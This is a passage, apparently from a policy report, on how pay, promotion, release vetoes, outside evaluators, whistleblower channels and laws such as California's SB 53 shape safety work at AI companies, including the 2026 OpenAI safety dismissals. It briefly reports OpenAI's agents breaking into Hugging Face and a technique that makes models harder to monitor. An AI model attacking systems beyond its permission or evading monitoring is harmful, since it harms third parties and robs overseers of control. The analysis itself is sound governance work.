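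OpenAI said at first that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with posts and an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table lists the reasons they say OpenAI gave them, taken from the letter and from posts quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

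| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared company secrets, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |
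| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening one sensitive message by accident within minutes |

Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models "monitorable", so that people can still read a model's reasoning and spot problems. The three also denied being the source for an article in The Information, a technology news site, about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own work.

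OpenAI disputed the three researchers' account. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued access for outside evaluators.

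It's still unclear how much METR had to do with the dismissals. Early reports, such as *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026), described an accusation that the researchers had shared material with an outside safety organisation. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to imply that this work was part of the problem. METR declined to comment.

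The researchers also stopped short of a flat denial. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be right if staff routinely ignored a written rule and managers let them. In that case, OpenAI's explanation looks sound if it dismissed everyone who broke the rule, and the researchers' looks sound if it dismissed only people who were pressing for more outside scrutiny. Neither side has published anything that would show which it did, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals as of early December 2026.

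In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that his alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts. He also said he had annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI said that his security concerns hadn't led to his dismissal. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggests office politics as another possible reason. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as CEO.

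Even if OpenAI's account of the 2026 dismissals is correct, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and could only guess what was allowed. Suppose an engineer with $4 million in unvested shares once thought that talking frankly to an outside evaluator carried a 1% chance of dismissal, and now thinks the chance is 5%. Her expected loss has risen from $40,000 to $200,000, though no rule has changed. OpenAI could reassure her by explaining what the three did wrong, but employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to discuss a dismissal.

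Some of this caution may be useful. An engineer who knows how OpenAI's agents broke into another company should think hard before sending the details to anyone. Caution becomes harmful when she can't tell which conversations are allowed and avoids them all. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. A clear answer would help even if Korbak and colleagues did break the rules.

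### Critics who kept working

There has been quite a lot of open dissent from current staff at these companies, which we would not expect if fear silenced nearly everyone there. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement that asked the American government to help AI companies slow down. Two years earlier, only four current OpenAI employees had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, all anonymously.

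OpenAI's staff had grown a lot in those two years, and the Hugging Face attack had just given them a new reason to worry. The later statement was also much safer to sign, because it didn't accuse their employer of anything. Still, hundreds of OpenAI employees supported a slowdown, and there is no sign of dismissals on that scale, which suggests that support alone wasn't enough to get someone dismissed. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", lost her job just over two months after the statement came out, but the reason she says OpenAI gave her was unrelated.

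Some employees have also criticised their employers when they resigned. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and that advertising would give OpenAI an incentive to influence them in ways nobody yet understands. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions.

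Hitzig's essay is the kind of criticism that OpenAI's old exit agreements would have forbidden, so the 2024 reversal seems to have made a difference. But both researchers spoke out as they were leaving. An employee who has decided to resign will lose her unvested shares anyway, so she risks much less by criticising the company than a colleague who wants to stay.

Safety researchers who leave rarely have trouble finding work. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI and joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed him there later in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, also went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after his dismissal.

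These examples show that well-known safety researchers are in demand, but not necessarily that companies tolerate critics. Of the three who joined Anthropic, only Leike is known for attacking OpenAI in public, and Anthropic had little reason to mind criticism of its main rival. A junior engineer who had publicly attacked all the frontier companies might find it harder to get hired.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

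Counting the cases on each side can't show whether retaliation is common or rare, as the exit agreements illustrate. Anyone who had tried in 2023 to estimate how former employees felt about OpenAI from their public statements would have found very few complaints, because hundreds of people had promised not to make any or to disclose that promise.

Silence is just as hard to interpret when nobody is forbidden to speak. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year. Goldman named ten people who had left and quoted public criticism from only one, Leike. Most of the others were presumably free to speak by then. They may have feared for their shares or their next job, but they may also have had no complaint or preferred to complain in private. Some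 may have left for better offers.

People who stay may also be quiet because they aren't worried. Many respected researchers think fears of AI wiping out humanity are exaggerated, and an employee who agrees has nothing to warn anyone about. Kokotajlo suggested to Goldman that incentives influence this view too. He wasn't surprised that AI companies conclude that it would be good for humanity if they won the race, since "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". If he is right, some employees are silent because of their pay but have never noticed a conflict between their pay and speaking out, so even an honest interview wouldn't reveal the influence of pay.

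Counting cases of retaliation can also mislead because the employer whose staff are most afraid might have none. A company may have no cases because its managers welcome criticism, or because its employees are so sure they would be dismissed that nobody objects to anything. A sudden run of disputes could even mean that employees have become braver.

A dismissal soon after a complaint may be a coincidence. Suppose 600 employees at a large company raise a safety concern in a given year, and the company dismisses 3% of its staff each year for unrelated reasons. Even without retaliation, an average of three of the 600 would be dismissed within two months of speaking up. If retaliation doubled that number, six people could each make a convincing case based on the timing, but only about half would be right.

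Outsiders usually cannot prove whether an employee was dismissed for raising concerns or for misconduct. A manager who wants to punish a critic can often cite a real breach of policy, or give no reason at all. Former employees, in turn, have an incentive to say they were dismissed for raising concerns, since that sounds better to the next employer than mishandling information.

A company could learn much more from its own records. It could compare the ratings, share grants and dismissals of employees who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who didn't, over the next two years. It could also check whether people who broke the same rule received the same punishment. No frontier AI company is known to have published such a comparison.

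## Whether changing pay, promotion and decision rights works

A company can change its employees' incentives without first finding out how much harm the old ones did. It might reward safety work, take back pay after a failure, pay safety testers in cash instead of shares, or let someone with nothing to gain from a release decide whether to proceed. AI developers have adopted some version of most of these remedies, but none is known to have published a comparison of staff behavior with and without one, so the measured effects come from outside these companies.

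| Remedy | Used by an AI developer? | Where researchers have measured its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in reviews and bonuses | Yes, by Microsoft for cybersecurity | Executive pay at listed companies |
| Clawbacks and deferred bonuses | Clawbacks only, for top executives | Company accounts and experiments |
| Cash instead of shares for risk evaluators | No known case | Nowhere directly |
| Pledges to donate shares | Yes, at Anthropic | Nowhere |
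| Separate safety reporting lines and vetoes | Yes, in several forms | Banks |
| Inspectors whom the company neither chooses nor pays | Only in part | Factories in India |

### Safety in reviews and bonuses

An employer can count safety in performance reviews to raise the reward for work that, according to the multitask model, people will otherwise neglect. In the earlier invented example, a week of testing raised an engineer's chance of promotion by one percentage point, and a week of release work raised it by four. If her manager gave equal credit for both, she would have no career reason to prefer release work, and even a slight concern for the public would lead her to test.

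In 2024, Microsoft linked its leaders' pay to security goals, according to Warren, in *Microsoft overhaul treats security as ‘top priority’ after a series of failures*. It was responding to a government panel, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which had concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft develops AI models and sells access to those of other companies, but the policy covered the security of all its products and was not specifically about dangerous AI.

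In August 2024 Kathleen Hogan, Microsoft's chief people officer, extended the policy to everyone. Her memo, which The Verge published, told staff facing a tradeoff to choose "security above all else". Employees had to explain in their reviews what they had done to make Microsoft more secure. Those who did too little could miss out on a promotion or pay rise, according to Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo*. GeekWire noted that Microsoft did not specify how much the change could affect bonuses.

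The requirement lasted about 15 months in that form. In November 2025 Microsoft dropped the separate security question from its review form, according to a Verge story that Digitpatrox reposted as *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. Employees must still have "at least one goal focused on security", so the company has weakened the policy without abolishing it. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella (2026) still listed security as one of the two and had Microsoft's new head of security report directly to him as chief executive.

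It's hard to tell whether the policy changed anyone's behaviour. Microsoft reported that 50,000 employees had taken part in its security academy, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*, but attending a course doesn't stop someone from rushing a launch. Employees also described their own security work in the reviews, and writing an impressive description takes much less time than finding a flaw.

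Microsoft treated two xAI products differently while the security question was still on its performance review form. The company was cautious about adding Grok 4 to its cloud service because of serious concerns about the model's output, and offered it to potential business customers only in private tests. But it quickly added xAI's coding model to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. One employee quoted in the Verge story complained of "a rushed security review" and "a coerced and unwilling engineering team". If that is accurate, the engineers already wanted to be careful, and a better score for security in their performance reviews would have done little to help them.

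Microsoft gave its chief executive, Satya Nadella, only a small financial incentive to improve security. In 2024 he asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million. Microsoft told shareholders in its annual statement that security would determine 10% of his cash bonus for the following year. Because most of his pay came in shares, security accounted for only about 1.25% of his total target pay, compared with about 29% for revenue growth in Azure and other cloud services.

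Microsoft's directors scored Nadella 140% out of 200% for security, partly because he had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to it. That figure measures Microsoft's effort rather than how secure its products became. With a score of zero, he would have lost about $1 million of his $96.4 million package. His pay fell to $90.6 million a year later, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that weaker Xbox revenue had helped lower his bonus.

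Studies of executive pay are somewhat more encouraging. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that large American companies that tied executives' pay to social or environmental goals later took more social initiatives and produced fewer emissions. Cohen, Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein (2023) also found better environmental and social results after companies in 21 countries adopted such goals, though no improvement in financial performance. But companies choose when to adopt these goals, so the goals may not have caused the improvements. For example, a board that has already decided to close a coal plant may add an emissions target to the chief executive's bonus because it knows she will meet it.

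Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, were much more sceptical. They found that just over half of America's largest listed companies used environmental or social goals to set the chief executive's pay. The companies usually disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how demanding the goals were, so a friendly board could set easy ones to pay the chief executive more. Even demanding goals cover only a few of the ways a company affects people, and executives may neglect the rest.

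Transocean paid its executives part of their safety bonus for 2010 even though its Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded that April, killing 11 people. The bonus formula measured the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole company, so Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety. After a public outcry, the executives donated the bonus to a fund for the victims' families.

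An AI company could easily make the same mistake. It can count how often users trick a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, so a bonus formula would probably rely on figures like that. But the failures that matter most are rare, and some may never have happened before. If the safety score determined more of their pay, staff would give it more attention but would also be more tempted to choose easy tests. Boeing took that risk in 2024, when it made safety and quality count for 60% of the annual bonus score for many staff in its commercial aircraft division.

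### Deferred pay and clawbacks

A skipped test may not cause harm until long after the company has paid that year's bonus. The company can instead wait several years before paying, or claw the money back if something goes wrong.

In the invented example, release work was worth $9,000 more to the engineer than testing, and a week of testing made a failure 0.5 percentage points less likely. If she stood to lose a $300,000 bonus after a failure, testing would be worth only $1,500 more to her. If she stood to lose $4 million in unvested shares, it would be worth $20,000 more, which is enough to change her decision. AI companies can therefore make an unusually powerful threat, provided that staff expect them to find out who skipped the test.

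Under ordinary vesting, an engineer who approves an unsafe model still receives all her shares as long as she keeps her job.

Most research on clawbacks concerns accounting. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2012) found that American companies which voluntarily adopted clawbacks had to correct their published accounts less often afterwards. In 2015, however, the same researchers found that managers manipulated the accounts less but made more business decisions that raised short-term profits, such as cutting research spending. Total earnings management did not fall.

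It makes sense that managers switched, because cutting research is legal and never leads to a correction. If an AI company clawed back pay whenever a model failed a particular test after release, we should similarly expect fewer failures on that test and less attention to everything else.

The drop in corrections may partly reflect executives resisting them, since a correction can cost them money. In an experiment with financial executives, Pyzoha (2015) found that under a clawback, those with more incentive pay were less willing to accept a correction proposed by an auditor, though a high-quality auditor reduced the problem. An AI company that clawed back pay after every disclosed incident would give its staff a reason to hide incidents. It would do better to take pay from people who conceal a failure and spare those who report their own mistakes.

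Some evidence suggests that the threat of a clawback makes people more careful. In a laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England, Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka (2018) found that participants took less risk if they could lose their bonus after a bad result. The effect weakened when participants had to reach a performance target to earn any bonus. Someone just short of the target has little to lose by gambling, and an AI team with a fixed launch date may be in the same position.

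Since late 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover any excess incentive pay that executives received because of accounting errors the company later corrected. The cover of Microsoft's annual report, filed in July (Microsoft, 2026), includes a box to tick if a correction required the company to check for such pay. Microsoft's own policy also lets it recover pay after misconduct. Anthropic has had to follow the national rule since its listing, but the rule will hardly affect safety there because it covers only executive officers and excludes shares that vest only with time. Releasing a dangerous model also doesn't usually make a company's accounts wrong.

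Wells Fargo's directors cancelled or took back about $69 million of John Stumpf's pay and $67 million of Carrie Tolstedt's because of the false accounts. The bank already had clawback policies while its staff were opening those accounts. Executives may reasonably ignore a threat that directors are likely to carry out only after a public scandal.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Another approach is to make sure the people who judge whether a model is safe don't lose money by calling it unsafe. A short essay, *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, argued in 2024 that nearly everyone responsible for raising the alarm at AI companies held shares that would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Paying these people in cash would remove that conflict of interest.

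In the rule for speaking up, paying cash instead of shares lowers L, the amount an employee would lose. An evaluator who would have lost $4 million in unvested shares might instead lose a year or two of salary. That could still be a lot of money, so she would also need some protection from dismissal. Cash would also remove her reason to protect the share price, which matters even if nobody threatens her job.

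One objection to replacing equity with cash is that young companies pay in shares because they don't have enough cash. A commenter on the essay estimated that mid-level engineers at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 people would cost around $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk, and on the same figures, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost less than $30 million a year. Even a company that is losing money can pay staff in cash by selling shares to investors.

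This objection may well be decisive for a start-up with a dozen employees, but it is weak for a company with OpenAI's revenue or for Anthropic, whose listing raised about $94 billion.

Recruitment is a bigger problem for these companies. An Anthropic evaluator who took cash instead of shares in 2024 would have watched her colleagues become multimillionaires while her own savings grew slowly. A company can pay cash equal to the shares' value on the day it grants them, but matching a later rise would be very expensive. If it doesn't match the rise, ambitious researchers may avoid safety jobs or move to model development as soon as they can. Paying only evaluators in cash could then leave the company with evaluators who are less biased but also less capable.

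Some commenters on the essay also objected that evaluators *should* have as much to lose as everyone else. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously if the person giving it is sacrificing her own money, and may distrust an evaluator whose pay makes her look like an outsider. Another commenter replied that a company's response to a measured risk shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money she gave up. That is surely right, but if executives don't behave that way, it would help to agree before the test on what result will stop the release, so that the evaluator doesn't have to persuade anyone afterwards.

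A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Executives have far more influence over releases than junior testers do, and they own far more shares. Paying testers in cash while the chief executive keeps billions of dollars in stock might make the testers report more honestly without changing what the company does with their results.

Money may also not be the main source of the bias. One Anthropic employee who holds shares has argued that friends, colleagues and a stable, high-status job distort people's judgment much more than equity does, and reports hardly ever thinking about the share price when advocating costly safety measures. People are often unaware of what influences them, so this report isn't strong evidence that equity has no effect. But if the employee is right about the social pressures, an evaluator with no shares would still face most of them.

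### Pledging shares to charity

Donating shares is a partial alternative, and Anthropic encourages it by matching donations. According to the same employee, relatively early staff can pledge up to half of their equity, and the company adds three shares for each one they give. Later staff can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. The employee's own pledge of half was legally binding.

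A pledge reduces what an employee can gain for herself, but her pledged shares are still worth more if the company grows. Suppose an early employee has $4 million in shares and pledges half. With the match, charities will receive $8 million. If a public warning halved the share price, she would lose $1 million of her own money instead of $2 million, but her charities would lose $4 million. If she values a dollar for those charities at more than 25 cents of her own money, she has more reason to stay quiet than if she had not pledged.

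Whether an employee's plan to give money to charity makes her conduct worse depends on what she cares about. If she wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, she has a reason not to help cause one, however much the charity would receive. But she can tell herself that the money will do more good than delaying one release, and that is easier to live with than wanting the money for herself.

The pledge would remove more of the conflict if the charity sold the shares immediately and bought something unrelated to AI. Neither she nor the charity would then gain if the donated shares rose in price. Restrictions on selling often prevent this, both at private companies and in the first year after Anthropic's listing. There seems to be no study of whether employees who pledge their shares judge risks differently from those who don't. A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't answer the question, because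 people who volunteer to give away half their wealth were probably unusual to begin with.

### Who decides whether to release a model

A company can give release decisions to people whose careers don't depend on releases, without changing anyone's pay. For instance, a safety officer with the power to delay a release could have overruled the OpenAI executives who cited the release date when asked for better monitoring.

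There is some evidence from banks that giving risk managers more pay and authority helps. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) rated large American banks on the strength of their risk management, partly by whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with stronger risk management before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to risky mortgage investments when it came. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive performed better during the crisis.

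Cautious banks are more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer, so part of this difference probably existed before the appointment. A bank's risk officer can also support an argument with decades of data on bad loans, while a safety officer at an AI company may have only a worrying test result and a hunch about what it means.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 AI developers. Nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. All 12 covered accountability in some way, such as oversight by a board or outside experts. These are written commitments, and the reliability of a commitment to halt depends on who decides whether the condition has been met.

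OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a release. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who doesn't work on OpenAI's products, has chaired it since 2024. This gives the committee some independence from the staff who want to launch, but its members depend on those staff for test results. Anthropic gave a similar role to an insider in 2024, when it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, responsible for overseeing its safety policy. Kaplan understands the models very well, but he also owns a large stake in the company that sells them.

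A veto also fails if people can bypass it. Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test, and there is no public sign that anyone was penalized for it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

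The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams took over separate parts of the work, and that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts disagree about whether what remains is still a team. For an employee's incentives, that matters less than who sets the risk leaders' pay, who can overrule them, and whether saying no would make their own teams miss a deadline. OpenAI hasn't disclosed these details.

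Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a reasonable case for integration, because a central team's warnings can go unread and the engineers who understand a model best may write none of the assessments. Someone who works alongside those engineers may find a problem months earlier, when it is easier to fix.

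The drawback is that she may also feel pressure to meet their deadline. If she has lunch with the people waiting to launch and the same manager rates them all, she has more to lose by delaying them than a member of a separate team would. Several moderate risks that add up to a serious one may also be harder to notice, because no single team now sees all of them. One person inside OpenAI told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't focused enough.

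OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6 Astra about a week after the reported reorganisation, but hasn't said who made the decision. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. These decisions are some evidence that the new structure can stop a release, at least soon after a very public failure. A delay in a year without such a failure, when a rival was about to launch, would be stronger evidence.

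### Evaluators from outside the company

The best evidence for changing who does the checking comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported results just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

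Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories later polluted less. Because the researchers chose the factories at random, we can be fairly confident that the new system caused both changes. We can't tell which part of the system mattered most, because the researchers introduced several parts together.

This experiment tested almost exactly what AI companies lack, since even outside testers generally work by agreement with the company whose models they test. To copy the Gujarat system more closely, the companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to hire evaluators, assign them to models and repeat some of their tests. Whether a model is dangerous is harder to measure than smoke, so repeated tests would disagree more often and catch fewer dishonest evaluators.

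The evaluators would also need a right of access. METR examined the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request, whereas the auditors in Gujarat didn't need a factory's invitation because the state required the audits.

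## Whether reporting channels and legal protection work

Outside evaluators can test only what a company lets them see, so regulators may not learn of a hidden problem unless an employee reports it. She may need both a good reporting channel, which makes it more likely that someone will act on her warning, and a good law, which makes retaliation rarer or less harmful. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring were willing to speak, but the company took no extra precautions.

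### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists seven serious weaknesses in the three-page policy. For instance, the legal team had too much control over reports, OpenAI didn't commit to telling employees what happened to their reports, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce the ban on retaliation in court.

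OpenAI replaced it in January 2026 with a 13-page version that separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional breaches of safety policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm people. Employees can report either kind to the compliance team or through an anonymous line, which lets staff ask the reporter questions without learning who they are.

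OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. In a misconduct case, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, interviews the people involved and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also ask some employees about a month later whether anyone has retaliated against them. For a safety concern, compliance staff and technical experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This review is explicitly not a formal investigation, but the reviewers can pass the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

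This is a reasonable way to handle honest disagreements, since an engineer who loses an argument about a test hasn't necessarily uncovered misconduct. But it could fail an employee whose bosses understand the danger and go ahead anyway. In the monitoring case, executives had the authority to decide and had read the warnings. A reviewer could have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision and closed the case. Nobody has reported whether the two employees also used the formal channel.

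The definition of retaliation has a similar weakness. It includes subtle acts such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A bad review after a complaint could be retaliation or performance management, and some insiders expect this kind of subtle penalty.

AIWI judged that the revision fully or partly met eight of its 13 recommendations. It still found no way to appeal and no assurance that OpenAI wouldn't use attorney-client privilege to keep its discussions of a report out of a retaliation case.

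Many whistleblower advocates object to any channel that company lawyers run. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group quoted by AIWI, warns that these lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". Such a channel can still suit reports of a flaw the executives don't know about, because the company also has an interest in preventing a disaster and its staff can understand a technical problem faster than an outsider. When a report accuses the executives themselves, a board committee or an outside investigator would be a better recipient. OpenAI has given its compliance team the central role, but hasn't explained how independent that team is from the lawyers and executives.

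Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, without a scandal to prompt it. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. Unpublished policies covered everything else. Staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, an outside supplier. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about him go to the company's president. Both are senior executives, so an employee who thinks the leadership is rushing a release might not trust either. Anthropic did promise to monitor compliance with the policy, including through external reviews, and AIWI said no other frontier company had publicly done this.

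### What the other companies disclose

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published the companies' answers to survey questions about whistleblowing. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer these questions, and Meta was not among the respondents. The table combines the survey answers with the two published policies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
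|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Partly | Google's general code of conduct only | No |
| Concerns covered | Misconduct and AI safety | Legal breaches and AI safety | Legal breaches and AI safety | Legal breaches only |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with no safeguards specified |
| Deadlines | Update within 30 days for misconduct | None given in the survey | Outcome within 90 days | None |
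| Published outcomes | No | No | No | No |

All four companies said their investigators could look into senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. None said its policy specified remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. An engineer with $4 million in unvested shares would probably care more about those remedies than about how quickly someone acknowledges her report.

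The companies supplied these answers themselves, and outsiders can't check most of them. Google DeepMind gave some of the most impressive answers, but AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that an evaluation of more than 70 companies' reporting systems in the Netherlands placed Google among the bottom three. Google may have better rules than it publishes, or its rules may look better in a survey than they work in practice.

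Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their full whistleblowing policies in January 2026, according to AIWI. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when a reporter asked whether they would, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* One AI company, which AIWI declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get the policies published.

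Even a good reporting policy does little if staff distrust it. Some insiders told AIWI they suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or might even be a trap. At least one former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on how to report. If so, employees couldn't take the training without alerting a manager they might want to report.

Companies could earn some trust by publishing how many reports they receive, how many lead to changes, and how many of the people who made reports still work there two years later. There is precedent for this, as just over half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published some whistleblowing statistics.

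### Who the law protects after a dangerous but lawful release

Suppose an engineer in California finds that, with a little persistence, users can get her company's new model to give very effective help with making conventional explosives and planning attacks. Her managers release it anyway, which breaks no law and no published promise. She writes to the state's attorney general, and the company fires her. This example is adapted from the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

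| Law | Does it protect her? |
|---|---|
| California's general statute | No, because the company broke no law |
| California's SB 53 | No, because conventional explosives are outside its definition of catastrophic risk |
| Existing federal law | Generally no |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the defence bill amendment (neither in force) | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| European Union law, if she worked there | Only if she reasonably believed the release broke EU law |
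| British law, if she worked there | Probably, because a danger to people's safety is enough |

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law or regulation, whether they tell the government or someone with authority inside the company. The law is strong, but it does not protect employees who report conduct that is dangerous if they have no reasonable basis to believe it is illegal.

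SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, fills part of this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear whistleblower protection as one way to make the industry more transparent. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

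The act protects reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

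If the model in the example gave the same help with a biological weapon, SB 53 could protect the engineer, depending on her job. The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague who writes training code and comes across the same result might have no protection.

The threshold is high even for serious warnings. If someone at OpenAI had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and reported it to the state, she could have relied on the catastrophic-risk clause only with reasonable cause to expect dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage, not just a break-in at another company.

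SB 53 is more useful when a company breaks its own safety commitments. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a promised test can now be a breach of state law. The general statute also protects employees in any job who report such a breach. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors every quarter, so these companies should already have many of the figures AIWI wants them to publish. AIWI noted that OpenAI's written policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or quarterly briefings, though the company may provide both.

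If a dismissed employee sues under either California law, she has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters when both sides have a plausible explanation, because the company can't win just by pointing to a rule she broke.

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railways, food and securities. Since Anthropic listed its shares, its staff have been covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, even if they report it only internally. The Dodd-Frank Act offers stronger remedies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it doesn't protect people who haven't reported to the SEC. An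 employee who reports only internally may therefore give up those remedies without knowing it.

State laws also vary. Illinois protects employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the conduct causing it is legal, and New York has a similar rule. The engineer in the example might have a legal claim if she worked in New York.

### Proposals in Congress

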